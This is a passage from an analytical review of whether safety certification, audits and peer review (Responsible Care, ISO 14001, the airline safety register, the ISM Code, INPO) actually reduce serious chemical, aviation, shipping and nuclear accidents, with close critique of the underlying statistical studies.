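These measures have little to do with the hazards Perrow had in mind. A refinery runs a complex, tightly coupled process but employs few people relative to its assets and spends little on research, so it would count as simple. Stocks of finished goods can keep customers supplied during a breakdown, but they don't give an operator more time to respond when a reactor overheats. The count of violations also gives a missing handrail the same weight as an untested relief valve. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of complexity and coupling are limited. Their results are evidence that certification improves regulatory compliance, and perhaps ordinary safety in busy factories, but the study did not test whether it prevents major accidents.

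### The accident triangle

People who apply the injury results to major accidents often rely on the accident triangle. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many have concluded that reducing the less serious accidents will reduce the major ones in proportion. On that reasoning, certification that cuts injuries by 20 per cent should also cut disasters by about 20 per cent.

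A looser version of the argument, which does not need a fixed ratio, is that one culture of care prevents both everyday injuries and severe failures. Managers who insist on tidy walkways and safety harnesses may also insist on testing relief valves. Elliott and colleagues describe this belief as common among practitioners, and there is some evidence linking culture to everyday injuries. They cite a safety management survey of topics such as management commitment and workers' knowledge, whose scores closely matched injury rates at 12 facilities. This evidence does not show whether the same culture also prevents explosions.

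The main objection is that the triangle adds up accidents with different causes. Suppose a chemical plant has 50 injuries a year, of which 48 are falls, cuts and strains and two are burns from leaking pipes. Certification reduces the total by 20 per cent, to 40. All ten prevented injuries could be from the first group, in which case the pipes leak as often as before and an explosion is just as likely. The total would also be 40 if the plant had fixed its pipes, preventing both burns, and prevented eight falls.

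Low injury rates may even make companies complacent about major hazards. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist whom Elliott and colleagues quote, argues that this can happen when companies focus on lost-time injuries, because they attend to what they measure. The Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia had an excellent safety record before its explosion, and BP took falling injury rates as a sign that its American refineries were controlling process risks. Financial incentives encourage the same mistake, because fewer injuries soon lower compensation costs, while the savings from preventing an explosion do not appear in a company's accounts.

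### Injury rates and chemical accidents

Elliott and colleagues noted that neither side of this argument had tested it against data, and then tested it themselves for American chemical facilities. They matched the RMP accident histories for 1996 to 2000, mainly by street address, with injury and illness figures the federal workplace safety agency collected over the same years. This gave them 1,086 facilities with both kinds of record. The average injury rate was 3.4 per 100 full-time workers per year.

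At first sight, the result appeared to be the opposite of what the triangle predicts. Facilities where a chemical accident had serious outcomes, such as a death, major damage or an evacuation, had an everyday injury rate of 2.62, which was 24 per cent lower than the 3.46 at other facilities. The rate was only 2 per cent lower at facilities where a chemical accident had injured someone than at the rest.

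The explanation is confounding, which here means that a third factor, the industry, affects both injuries and major accidents. Poultry processors had many everyday injuries but relatively small quantities of dangerous chemicals, mostly for refrigeration, while petrochemical plants had few injuries but far larger quantities of chemicals that could explode. An invented example with 1,000 poultry plants and 1,000 petrochemical plants shows how strong the effect can be. In this example, the half of the plants with more injuries within each industry is twice as likely to have a major accident.

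| Group of 500 plants | Injuries per 100 workers | Chance of a major accident | Plants with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry, fewer injuries | 6 | 1% | 5 |
| Poultry, more injuries | 10 | 2% | 10 |
| Petrochemicals, fewer injuries | 1 | 8% | 40 |
| Petrochemicals, more injuries | 2 | 16% | 80 |

In both industries, a high injury rate is a warning sign of explosions. Across the two industries combined, though, the 135 plants with an accident average 2.4 injuries per 100 workers and the other 1,865 average 4.9. Judging by these averages alone, injuries would seem to protect against explosions.

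To remove the confounding, Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score based on the largest quantity of each regulated chemical it held and the threshold quantity at which the rules begin to apply:

total hazard = sum over all chemicals of log₂(largest quantity / threshold quantity)

A site with one chemical at eight times the threshold scores 3, and each doubling of the quantity adds 1. The researchers then estimated how the odds of an accident changed with the injury rate among facilities with similar scores. No statistically significant association remained. For chemical accidents with injuries, the p-value was .14, meaning that if there were no real association, chance would produce one at least that strong 14 per cent of the time. For the more serious outcomes, the p-value was .091. There was also no significant association in separate analyses of food processors and chemical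 manufacturers, which covered only accidents with injuries.

This null result rests on only 53 facilities that had one of the serious outcomes. If the half of the facilities with fewer injuries had a 50 per cent lower accident risk than the rest, a simple comparison would have had about a 70 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If their risk was 25 per cent lower, the chance would have been about 20 per cent. Adjusting for hazard reduces these chances. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong link between everyday injuries and serious chemical accidents, but poor evidence against a weak one. A worker hurt in a chemical release should also appear in both the injury records and the accident records, and that overlap alone should have produced some association.

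The one hint of a link was that facilities with more than ten injuries per 100 workers, about three times the average, seemed more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone. An extremely high injury rate may therefore be a sign of a badly run plant, even if a low rate is no reassurance. This does little to support the case for certification, because a 20 per cent reduction would take an average facility from 3.4 injuries per 100 workers to 2.7, and both rates are well below the range where the hint appeared.

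Defenders of the triangle can reply that this test used the wrong small events. Heinrich's ratio described accidents of the same kind, so it never implied that preventing sprained ankles would prevent explosions. Burns from leaking flanges would be a fairer test, because the same leaks could feed a fire. Elliott and colleagues used the total number of injuries and illnesses, so a few burns would be hard to detect among the strains and cuts.

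The reply is sound, but it applies equally to the evidence in favour of certification. Viswanathan and colleagues, like the Danish and Canadian researchers, sorted injuries by how serious they were or how much work people missed. Severity is a poor guide to cause, since a fall from a ladder can kill and a large gas leak may injure nobody. Their results therefore cannot show whether certified sites had fewer leaks. Researchers need records of leaks, fires and releases to determine that.

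## Certified chemical plants and their accident records

Responsible Care gives researchers their best chance to study accidents more serious than everyday injuries. The programme covers a single hazardous industry, American employers must report their worst accidents to the government, and outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. One team has studied how membership affected accidents before then, and another has studied what certification added.

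### Membership without certification

In the 1990s, membership committed a company to ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required companies to perform certain functions but set no level of performance. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the trade association. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short of the codes.

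A company had reasons to join even if it planned to change nothing. King and Lenox point out that membership made careless companies look like careful ones and let a member show, after an accident, that it had followed accepted practice. The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began, which could be true even if accidents were as frequent as before.

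Finger and Gamper-Rabindran were the first to test whether membership reduced accidents, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They thought it might do so by keeping senior managers' attention on safety, since chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and faced pressure from their peers at regional meetings. They combined accident records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, with EPA's pollution data for 2,963 chemical plants, owned by 1,867 firms, from 1988 to 2001.

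The study counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. Employers had to report these accidents, and there were 304 in 23,780 plant-years. They are much more severe than most of the injuries in studies of OHSAS 18001, but they are an imperfect measure of major accidents because the count includes fatal falls and leaves out chemical releases that did not seriously injure any worker.

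Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, 42 per cent more than the 1.12 at other plants, so membership was not a sign of a safer plant. This does not mean that membership made plants dangerous, since members may well have run more hazardous processes. In later data, their plants also released more pollution and belonged to larger firms.

### Separating membership from the kind of firm that joins

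To estimate the effect of membership, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran adjusted for plant size, industry, pollution, past inspections and several other characteristics. To account for differences that no database records, such as how much a firm's managers worry about explosions, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a firm's chance of joining but has no other influence on its accidents.

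The instrument for Responsible Care membership was the share of a firm's reported toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law obliges plants to control. Responsible Care asks its members to cut pollution as well as to improve safety. Joining brings good publicity and costs little extra for a firm that emits mostly hazardous air pollutants, because it has to cut its emissions anyway, while a firm that emits mostly other chemicals would have to pay for cuts that the law does not require. In the data, firms with a higher share were more likely to be members.

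Suppose that 40 per cent of plants at high-share firms are members, compared with 30 per cent at low-share firms, and that the two groups have 1.2 and 1.3 accidents per 100 plants a year. If the emissions share affects accidents only through membership, then 10 extra percentage points of membership prevented 0.1 accidents per 100 plants. Making every plant a member would prevent ten times as many, or one accident per 100 plants a year. The method also multiplies errors by ten, so even a slight direct effect of the emissions share on accidents would make the estimate for membership wrong by ten times that effect.

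Finger and Gamper-Rabindran make a reasonable case for ruling out a direct effect. They argue that the equipment that removes pollutants from a plant's exhaust is separate from the guards and pressure controls that prevent accidents, and that different agencies regulate the two. Chronic poisoning also takes years to develop, so cleaner air would not quickly reduce the number of workers in hospital. However, Li and colleagues note that the emissions share also depends on what a firm makes and how. Some chemical processes are more likely to explode than others. The adjustments for industry and pollution should remove part of this problem, but probably not all of it.

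### An impossible pair of estimates

The statistical model compares estimates of how many accidents the same members' plants would have had with Responsible Care and without it. The table's second row covers accidents that arose from leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, or that led OSHA to cite a breach of a rule related to the programme's codes.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Other plants, actual | Members, actual | Members without the programme, modelled | Members with it, modelled | Modelled fall |
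|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69.3%) |
| Process-safety or code-related | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (85.9%) |
| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

The first two rows cannot both be right. Members could not have had 6.70 process-safety or code-related accidents per 100 plants and only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, because the total includes every process-safety or code-related accident.

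The contradiction is possible because the researchers ran the model separately for each category, and the method doesn't require the results to add up. Each run also estimates the correlation between the unrecorded characteristics that lead firms to join and those that cause accidents. This correlation was 0.29 for all accidents and 0.52 for the narrower category. A positive correlation means that the firms that joined were more accident-prone than their recorded characteristics suggest. The stronger the correlation, the higher the model's estimate of how many accidents these firms would have had without the programme, and therefore of how many the programme prevented.

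The assumption is that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had nearly four times the accident rate of other plants, and nine times the rate in the narrower category. On that assumption, the programme prevented about 237 accidents over the whole period at plants that actually had about 126.

Both estimates are also imprecise and significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent. Averaged over all plants, not just members' plants, the fall in all accidents was about 1.8 per 100 plants a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 fewer accidents to 0.4 more. The interval for process-safety accidents runs from about 6 fewer to 0.4 more. Because the two intervals overlap so much, there is no good evidence that the programme did more to prevent process-safety accidents than accidents in general.

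As a check, the researchers also used propensity-score matching, which gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents prevented by membership per 100 plants a year. The actual rate was 1.59, so by this estimate it would have been 2.25 without membership. That implies a fall of about 29 per cent, which would still be substantial.

The gap between 0.66 and 2.99 comes mostly from how the two methods treat unrecorded differences between members and other firms. Matching does not adjust for them, so it will understate the benefit if accident-prone firms were more likely to join. That is plausible, since these firms have more to gain from a better reputation. The instrumental-variable model allows for such differences, but it depends heavily on the instrument and on the assumed shape of the distributions, and it has produced at least one impossible figure. The matching estimate is therefore a safer guide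 to the size of the effect, though unrecorded differences could still bias it.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate savings of $180 million to $800 million a year, a range that appears to reflect the same disagreement. They put property damage at $26 million per accident, so across 1,037 plants, 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants saves about $180 million, and 2.99 fewer saves about $800 million. That damage figure looks high for a count of accidents that includes falls.

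### What the outside audit added

None of these estimates concerns certification, because the data end in 2001 and certification became a requirement in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied the requirement using difference-in-differences, with other chemical plants as the comparison group. The published sample has 10,315 yearly observations of 1,136 facilities, owned by 566 firms, between 1996 and 2010. They found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents, even after accounting for the kinds of firm that join.

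In a 2014 working paper, Li and colleagues used a larger sample of 1,460 facilities and 956 firms from 1995 to 2010. They used the same definition of an accident as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran and counted 150 accidents.

| | 1995–2004 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at members' plants | 32 (3.2 a year) | 23 (3.8 a year) |
| Accidents at other plants | 59 (5.9 a year) | 36 (6.0 a year) |

After adjustment, certification was associated with 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, which is practically zero, with a confidence interval from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members' plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the data are compatible with certification halving their accidents or raising them by three-quarters.

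This comparison isolates the effect of adding an outside audit to a management system that members already had, since they had followed the codes for years with peer reviews. The result therefore does not show that having a management system makes no difference, and a company that had to build one for its first certificate might gain more.

### Four explanations for the missing effect

The simplest explanation is that the audits prevented no accidents. Li and colleagues suggest that safety measures are in a company's own interest, so plants take them whether or not they are audited. This may be true of cheap measures but is less convincing for expensive ones that guard against an accident no current manager expects to see.

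They also suggest that the programme had already achieved its gains before 2005, citing Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's result for the early years and their own failure to find a benefit of membership between 1995 and 2010 with a similar model. A later version of that analysis is evidence against this. In a supplement with the same title as the published paper, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) reran Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's model separately for the years before and after the certification requirement. Between 1995 and 2004, members seemed to have more accidents than comparable plants, though the difference was not statistically significant. Between 2005 and 2010 they had fewer, a difference significant at the 10 per cent level. Any early gain must have come mostly before 1995, and members' relative record seems to have improved after certification rather than levelled off.

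However, the rerun is not good evidence that certification worked, because the instrument's relationship with membership was inconsistent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that firms with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. In the working paper, the share did not significantly predict membership, and in the supplement, firms with a high share were less likely to join, a result significant at the 10 per cent level for 1995 to 2004. Li and colleagues had expected a negative relationship, reasoning that firms already paying for compulsory controls would not want the extra cost of a voluntary programme. Either direction is plausible, but an instrument whose effect changes direction between samples cannot support precise estimates in either sample. This also weakens the earlier finding that membership prevented most accidents.

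A third possibility is that the rest of the industry caught up. OSHA introduced its process safety rule in 1992, and by 2002 the American Chemistry Council recognised that government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. If other plants had improved enough after 2005 to hide a benefit of certification, their accidents should have become rarer. Together they had about six a year both before and after, though their rate may have fallen a little because the sample grew slightly. Most of the catching up could have happened before 1995, which would help explain why membership made a difference in the early years, but not why certification made none later.

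The low number of accidents is enough to explain the result. The working paper would have had the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if certification prevented more than nine in ten of members' accidents. If it prevented half, the chance would have been about one in three. The published sample has half as many observations. In the supplement, its estimates for the numbers of injuries and hospital admissions both suggested reductions, but each was about as large as its standard error, the typical size of a chance error.

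The researchers treated every member's plant as certified from 2005, although companies had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round of audits. This would make a real effect even harder to see, because 13 of the 23 accidents after the change happened in 2005 and 2006, when some of the plants had probably not yet had an audit. The year-by-year results do not settle whether the effect grew later. Members had no accidents in 2009, which gave a significant reduction for that year in the main model, but they had also had none in 2004, before the requirement began.

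The researchers also had no membership records for 2002 to 2004, because the American Chemistry Council refused to provide them. If a firm was a member in 2001 but not in 2005, they dropped its plants from the data after 2001. Some of these firms may have left to avoid an audit. If they were the most careless members, then certification screened out careless firms, as a threshold is supposed to, and the study could not have detected this effect.

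The working paper's confidence interval excludes a further reduction as large as the 69 per cent that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated for membership. It is consistent with a modest benefit, such as a reduction of a fifth, and also with none.

More recently, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reported a 24 per cent fall since 2017 in Tier 1 process safety events, the most serious class of unplanned releases, and more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. Tier 1 events are the right ones to count, and they are more common than deaths, but the Council gives no figures for plants outside the programme, so the report does not show whether plants in the programme did better.

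### British inspectors' scores

A British study, the Environment Agency's *Environmental Management Systems & Operator Performance* (2003), had a better measure of smaller failures and reached a clearer result. Researchers asked 1,279 sites with permits under a national pollution-control regime whether they had a certified environmental management system, and 843 replied. Some had ISO 14001, and a few also belonged to the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), a more demanding European Union programme.

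The Agency's inspectors had already scored the sites from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on seven aspects of performance. The researchers excluded the score for the management system itself, so that certified sites would not get credit merely for being certified. Five of the remaining six aspects concerned procedures, such as record-keeping, maintenance and training, and the last covered incidents, complaints and permit breaches.

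| | No certified system (503 sites) | ISO 14001 (253 sites) | EMAS (26 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for six aspects | 20.5 | 22.0 | 24.2 |
| Plant maintenance | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Management and training | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Incidents, complaints and breaches | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Certified sites scored higher on all five procedural aspects but not significantly higher on incidents. The whole advantage of ISO 14001 sites came from procedures. Inspectors also scored the hazard of each process, and ISO 14001 sites were no more hazardous than uncertified sites, so more dangerous processes do not explain the lack of a significant difference in incidents. EMAS sites were slightly more hazardous.

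This null result is much more informative than the one for Responsible Care, because every site had a score. The confidence interval for the difference in incident scores between ISO 14001 and uncertified sites is about 0.2 points either way. Sites that had faced enforcement action scored nearly 0.9 points below average on incidents, so the scale can detect real differences. Any advantage of ISO 14001 sites must have been small by comparison.

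The inspectors' procedural scores were also only weakly related to their incident scores. The procedural scores were moderately correlated with one another (0.44 to 0.57), but their correlations with the incident score were only 0.23 to 0.28, so a site's procedural score accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in its incident score. Inspectors knew which sites had certificates and may have judged their paperwork more kindly, which would have overstated the certified sites' procedural advantage.

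Sites with ISO 14001 improved by 1.0 point a year, compared with 0.26 at uncertified sites. This comparison seems to use the full score, which includes points for the management system, so the score of a site that gained its certificate between two inspections would have improved automatically.

The comparison of enforcement records is much weaker. Of 1,100 enforcement actions over two years, 129 concerned sites of this kind, and the researchers could link only 55 of those to a site whose certification they knew. ISO 14001 sites accounted for 13 of the 55, when their number would suggest about 18. By a rough calculation, their risk of enforcement could have been anywhere from 60 per cent lower to 40 per cent higher than that of uncertified sites. EMAS sites accounted for seven actions, four times their share, but those seven involved only three companies.

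The incident score is also limited because it combines complaints about smells with releases that could have killed people. The study dates from the early years of ISO 14001, too. The Environment Agency expected the findings to guide a European follow-up project, REMAS, whose stated aim was to demonstrate the benefits of externally verified systems for regulators.

### Pollution

Plants emit pollution all the time, so researchers can measure it far more precisely than accidents. Responsible Care membership looks worse on pollution than on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, using the same period and similar methods, estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. They attribute the contrast to cost, because preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and liability, while cutting legal emissions often requires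 new equipment and earns nothing.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Their 2013 draft had found a reduction. Li and colleagues relied on that draft in 2014 when they argued that outside audits help where a programme is failing, as with pollution, but add nothing where it already works, as with safety. The published result removes the main support for their argument.

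### Fewer inspections for members

Regulators with few inspectors are tempted to visit certified companies less often. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found strong evidence that OSHA did this in the American chemical industry. Members of Responsible Care had fewer planned inspections than other firms, and those inspections may have been more lenient. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, because OSHA also inspects plants after accidents and complaints.

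Planned inspections are the best test of favourable treatment because a plant's current performance does not trigger them. The direction of causation is still uncertain, since a firm might join because inspectors keep visiting. An earlier draft, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2016), used a statistical correction for this possibility and reached the same conclusion about planned visits.

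Fewer planned visits could make plants less safe, because inspectors can find faults before they hurt anyone. In Li and colleagues' 2014 data, each inspection in the previous two to five years was associated with about 0.6 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. That figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because accidents trigger inspections and the model compares each plant with its own average. A plant that had its only accident early will therefore seem to have become safer after the inspection that followed.

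Lighter inspection of certified companies makes sense if they are less likely to break the rules, even if certification isn't the reason. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, Foster and Gutierrez (2016) report that plants were more likely to get certified under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a voluntary environmental scheme, if they could comply at lower cost. Regulators seem to have used the certificate to sort plants, and the programme led to more inspections and better targeting.

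The Environment Agency study found that certified sites had as many incidents as other sites, and advised against reducing their compliance inspections. In the American data, by contrast, members' plants had 42 per cent more serious accidents than other plants between 1988 and 2001, and about a quarter more between 1995 and 2010, though chance could explain the second difference. OSHA made fewer planned visits to members' plants, even though they had the higher accident rate.

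## Audited airlines, ships and nuclear plants

Audits for ISO certificates have to suit almost any company, but airlines, shipping companies and American nuclear plants also have audits designed for their own industry. All three industries record serious events, so if auditing by specialists predicts control of rare, severe failures, the evidence should be easiest to find in these industries.

### The airline register

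The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, created the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. Auditors from IATA-accredited organisations examine how an airline manages and controls its operations, and airlines that pass join a register for two years, according to WordDisk's *IOSA*. The audit covers general management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin safety, ground handling, cargo and security. IATA members must stay on the register, and other airlines can apply to join.

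In January 2026 the register listed 450 airlines, 344 of them IATA members. They made about 80 per cent of the flights in IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), which compares their accidents with those of other airlines.

| | Registered airlines | Unregistered airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 2025 | 30 | 21 |
| Accidents per million flights, 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |
| Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 | 0.92 | 2.40 |

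In the five-year figures, unregistered airlines had 2.6 times the accident rate of registered ones (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 3.4), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

But most of these accidents were far from disasters. IATA counts any accident that causes more than $1 million of damage, and the threshold is lower for cheap aircraft. Only eight of the 51 accidents in 2025 killed anyone, and nine were tailstrikes, in which the tail scrapes the runway.

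The figures for deaths are much less stable. IATA's measure of fatality risk weights each fatal accident by the share of people on board who died. For unregistered airlines, it was 0.00 per million flights in 2024, lower than for registered airlines, but 0.45 in 2025, about five times the figure for registered airlines that year. A few crashes can reverse the comparison from one year to the next.

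The comparison also depends on which airline IATA counts a crash against. In 2018, an aircraft that Cubana had leased with its crew from Global Air crashed. IATA counted the accident against unregistered airlines because Global Air was not on the register, although the passengers were flying with Cubana, which had to be on it as an IATA member.

### Aircraft, region and national oversight

Registered and unregistered airlines fly different mixes of aircraft. Between 2021 and 2025, turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million flights and jets had 0.98. By IATA's figures, unregistered airlines made more than half of their 2025 flights by jet, so its statement that they operate mainly turboprops is wrong if "mainly" refers to flights. Unregistered airlines made about 8.2 million flights that year, while turboprops made only about 3.7 million worldwide.

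The type of aircraft could still explain much of the difference. Suppose each type had its average accident rate no matter who flew it. If unregistered airlines made all the turboprop flights, their overall accident rate would be 2.3 times that of registered airlines, or about 1.7 times if they made two-thirds of those flights.

Comparing only jets is therefore more informative. IATA gives the five-year rate for its members' jets as 0.78. Its other totals imply a rate of roughly 1.6 for non-members' jets, which is still about twice as high. This is only an approximate test of the register, because about 100 registered airlines are not IATA members.

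Accident rates vary even more by region than by aircraft type. African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights between 2021 and 2025, and North Asian airlines had 0.18. In 2025 IATA members had lower rates than non-members in six of eight regions, including Africa, where the rate was 1.60 for members and 22.62 for non-members. Non-members had lower rates in North Asia and in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. Some of these regional rates are based on only one or two accidents, but registered African airlines already had less than half the accident rate of unregistered ones in 2018, according to 50SkyShades' *2018 airline safety performance released by IATA*.

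Countries within a region also differ in how well they supervise airlines. According to the same release, only 26 African countries had implemented at least 60 per cent of the United Nations aviation agency's safety standards by the end of 2017. An airline with a competent national regulator probably passes the audit more easily and would probably have fewer accidents even without it.

No independent study of IOSA appears to have adjusted for aircraft, region and oversight together. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker showed that such work is possible by analysing airline accident rates in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 with statistical controls, but they studied corporate governance rather than IOSA. IATA presents the difference in accident rates between registered and other airlines as support for standardised oversight. Its figures support treating registration as a sign of a safer airline, but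 a selection effect alone could produce that difference.

### Two certificates for every ship

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code followed a series of shipping disasters in which investigators blamed the company ashore as well as the crew. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted the code in 1993 and made it compulsory in 1998. It requires each shipping company to run a safety management system but, like the ISO standards, leaves the company to identify its own risks and write its own procedures.

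A shipping company needs a document of compliance, which depends on a yearly check of its management ashore. Each of its ships needs a safety management certificate, with checks about every two and a half years. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, is responsible for both. Most flag states delegate the work to classification societies, private organisations that also inspect ships' hulls and machinery. Countries can also inspect ships that visit their ports and detain those with serious faults.

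The code is compulsory, so there is no large group of similar uncertified ships for comparison, and a valid certificate does little to distinguish one ship from another.

Researchers have therefore compared casualties before and after the ISM Code. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), written by an expert panel, reports that the world fleet lost about 200 ships a year three decades ago and 26 in 2023. Ship design, navigation equipment and weather forecasting also improved over those decades, so the code cannot account for the whole decline. Reported serious casualties, such as fires, collisions and groundings, rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. Bhattacharya's *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (2012) cites insurance data showing that total losses had fallen since 1998 but serious losses had more than quadrupled.

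Ships may have become better at surviving accidents without becoming better at avoiding them. Companies may also report more accidents now, as the code requires, and the raw counts are not adjusted for the number of ships at sea. Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009), in *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 268 accidents, but a before-and-after study of one country's fleet cannot separate the code's effect from the effects of other changes. The IMO panel judged most studies of the code's effect inconclusive.

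### Faults on certified ships

Ships trading internationally need valid certificates, so port inspections independently check what the certifiers approved. In the Asia-Pacific region, 22 port authorities share their results under an agreement called the Tokyo MoU. In 2023 they made 30,887 inspections and found faults related to the ISM Code in 1,190 of them, about 4 per cent. They detained more than a third of those ships. Between 2013 and 2023, 39 per cent of all detentions involved an ISM fault, most often in maintenance or shipboard operations.

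The number of inspections that found ISM faults halved over that decade, from 2,329. This may overstate the improvement, because detentions involving such faults fell by only about a quarter. Recording practices also seem to have changed. Inspectors listed 3,100 separate ISM faults in 2013, but in 2023 they listed exactly one for each inspection that found any. The percentages don't describe the whole fleet either, since most port authorities choose ships for inspection partly by risk.

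The certifiers' own records vary more than the port data. Between 2019 and 2023, one classification society found breaches of the code in about 9 per cent of its checks, another in 45 to 50 per cent, and most of the rest in 20 to 30 per cent, though all apply the same code. The societies' clients may have differed in quality, but each society found breaches about as often in company offices as on ships, as you would expect if some societies were simply stricter. One shipping company told IMO's panel that its ships had passed flag-state audits with no findings, and that a port inspector or an oil company had then reported 20 within weeks. Oil companies have long had their own scheme for judging tanker operators, partly because they lacked confidence in ISM certification.

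The panel also read 65 investigation reports on maritime accidents. Weaknesses in the safety management system had contributed to 53 of the accidents, and the panel's two analysts thought that an earlier inspection could certainly or probably have found the weakness in 50 cases. However, the analysts knew how each voyage had ended and did not examine ships that had avoided accidents, which weakens this evidence. If most ships had similar weaknesses, finding them would not help an inspector predict which ship would have an accident.

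Crews have reasons to hide the events that would make the safety system more informative. Seafarers told the panel that they feared blame or dismissal for reporting problems, and one classification society described companies that set a target of zero audit findings, which leads captains to dispute every finding. At the two tanker companies that Bhattacharya studied, managers described their safety systems as robust, while seafarers said their own experience kept them safe.

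### Peer review at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described INPO's evaluations in detail.

INPO evaluated each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one visit. The team spent two weeks analysing the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they observed maintenance, engineering and operators' responses to simulated emergencies. INPO avoided writing its reports as checklists to discourage plants from merely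 ticking boxes.

Each site then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent received a 1, 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. INPO's president revealed the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and the head of any plant with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5, which no site had received since the late 1980s, meant a shutdown. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes one utility's chairman as saying he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal plants.

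A poor grade also cost a plant money, because the industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums to the best plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, made its own inspections and could close a plant. INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular sites.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread problems, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, and several of the utility's executives lost their jobs after INPO strongly criticized their plan for restarting the plant. INPO had clearly identified a badly run plant, but its warnings helped bring about the shutdown, so the shutdown is not independent evidence that poor evaluations predict accidents.

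The commission credited INPO with helping to reduce emergency reactor shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation since the 1980s. But regulation and technology also changed over that period, and no comparable American plants were outside INPO. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether INPO's grades predict later events, and outsiders cannot easily run one because the grades are secret. Even with the grades, researchers would have to rely on lesser events such as emergency shutdowns, since only seven to ten sites had a grade of 3 or 4 at any one time.

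### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracks in the tubes that carry the control rods through the lid. As the water evaporated, the acid stayed behind and ate through about six inches of steel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only a stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining did not break, and the cavity caused no accident.

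Davis-Besse had a programme for controlling boric acid corrosion that required staff to clean and inspect the equipment, but NRC inspectors found that the plant had not carried it out effectively for years. Evidence of the corrosion was present by 1998 at the latest. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* describes boric acid and particles of corroded metal clogging filters, deposits building up on the air coolers, and large amounts of acid on the reactor lid.

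If INPO kept to its two-year cycle, it should have evaluated Davis-Besse about twice between 1998 and the discovery of the hole, but years of expert peer review did not lead anyone to it. The plant's grades do not appear to be public. Good grades would have been badly misleading, while poor grades would mean that the evaluators had recognised a weak plant but pressure from other chief executives had not made it deal with the corrosion.

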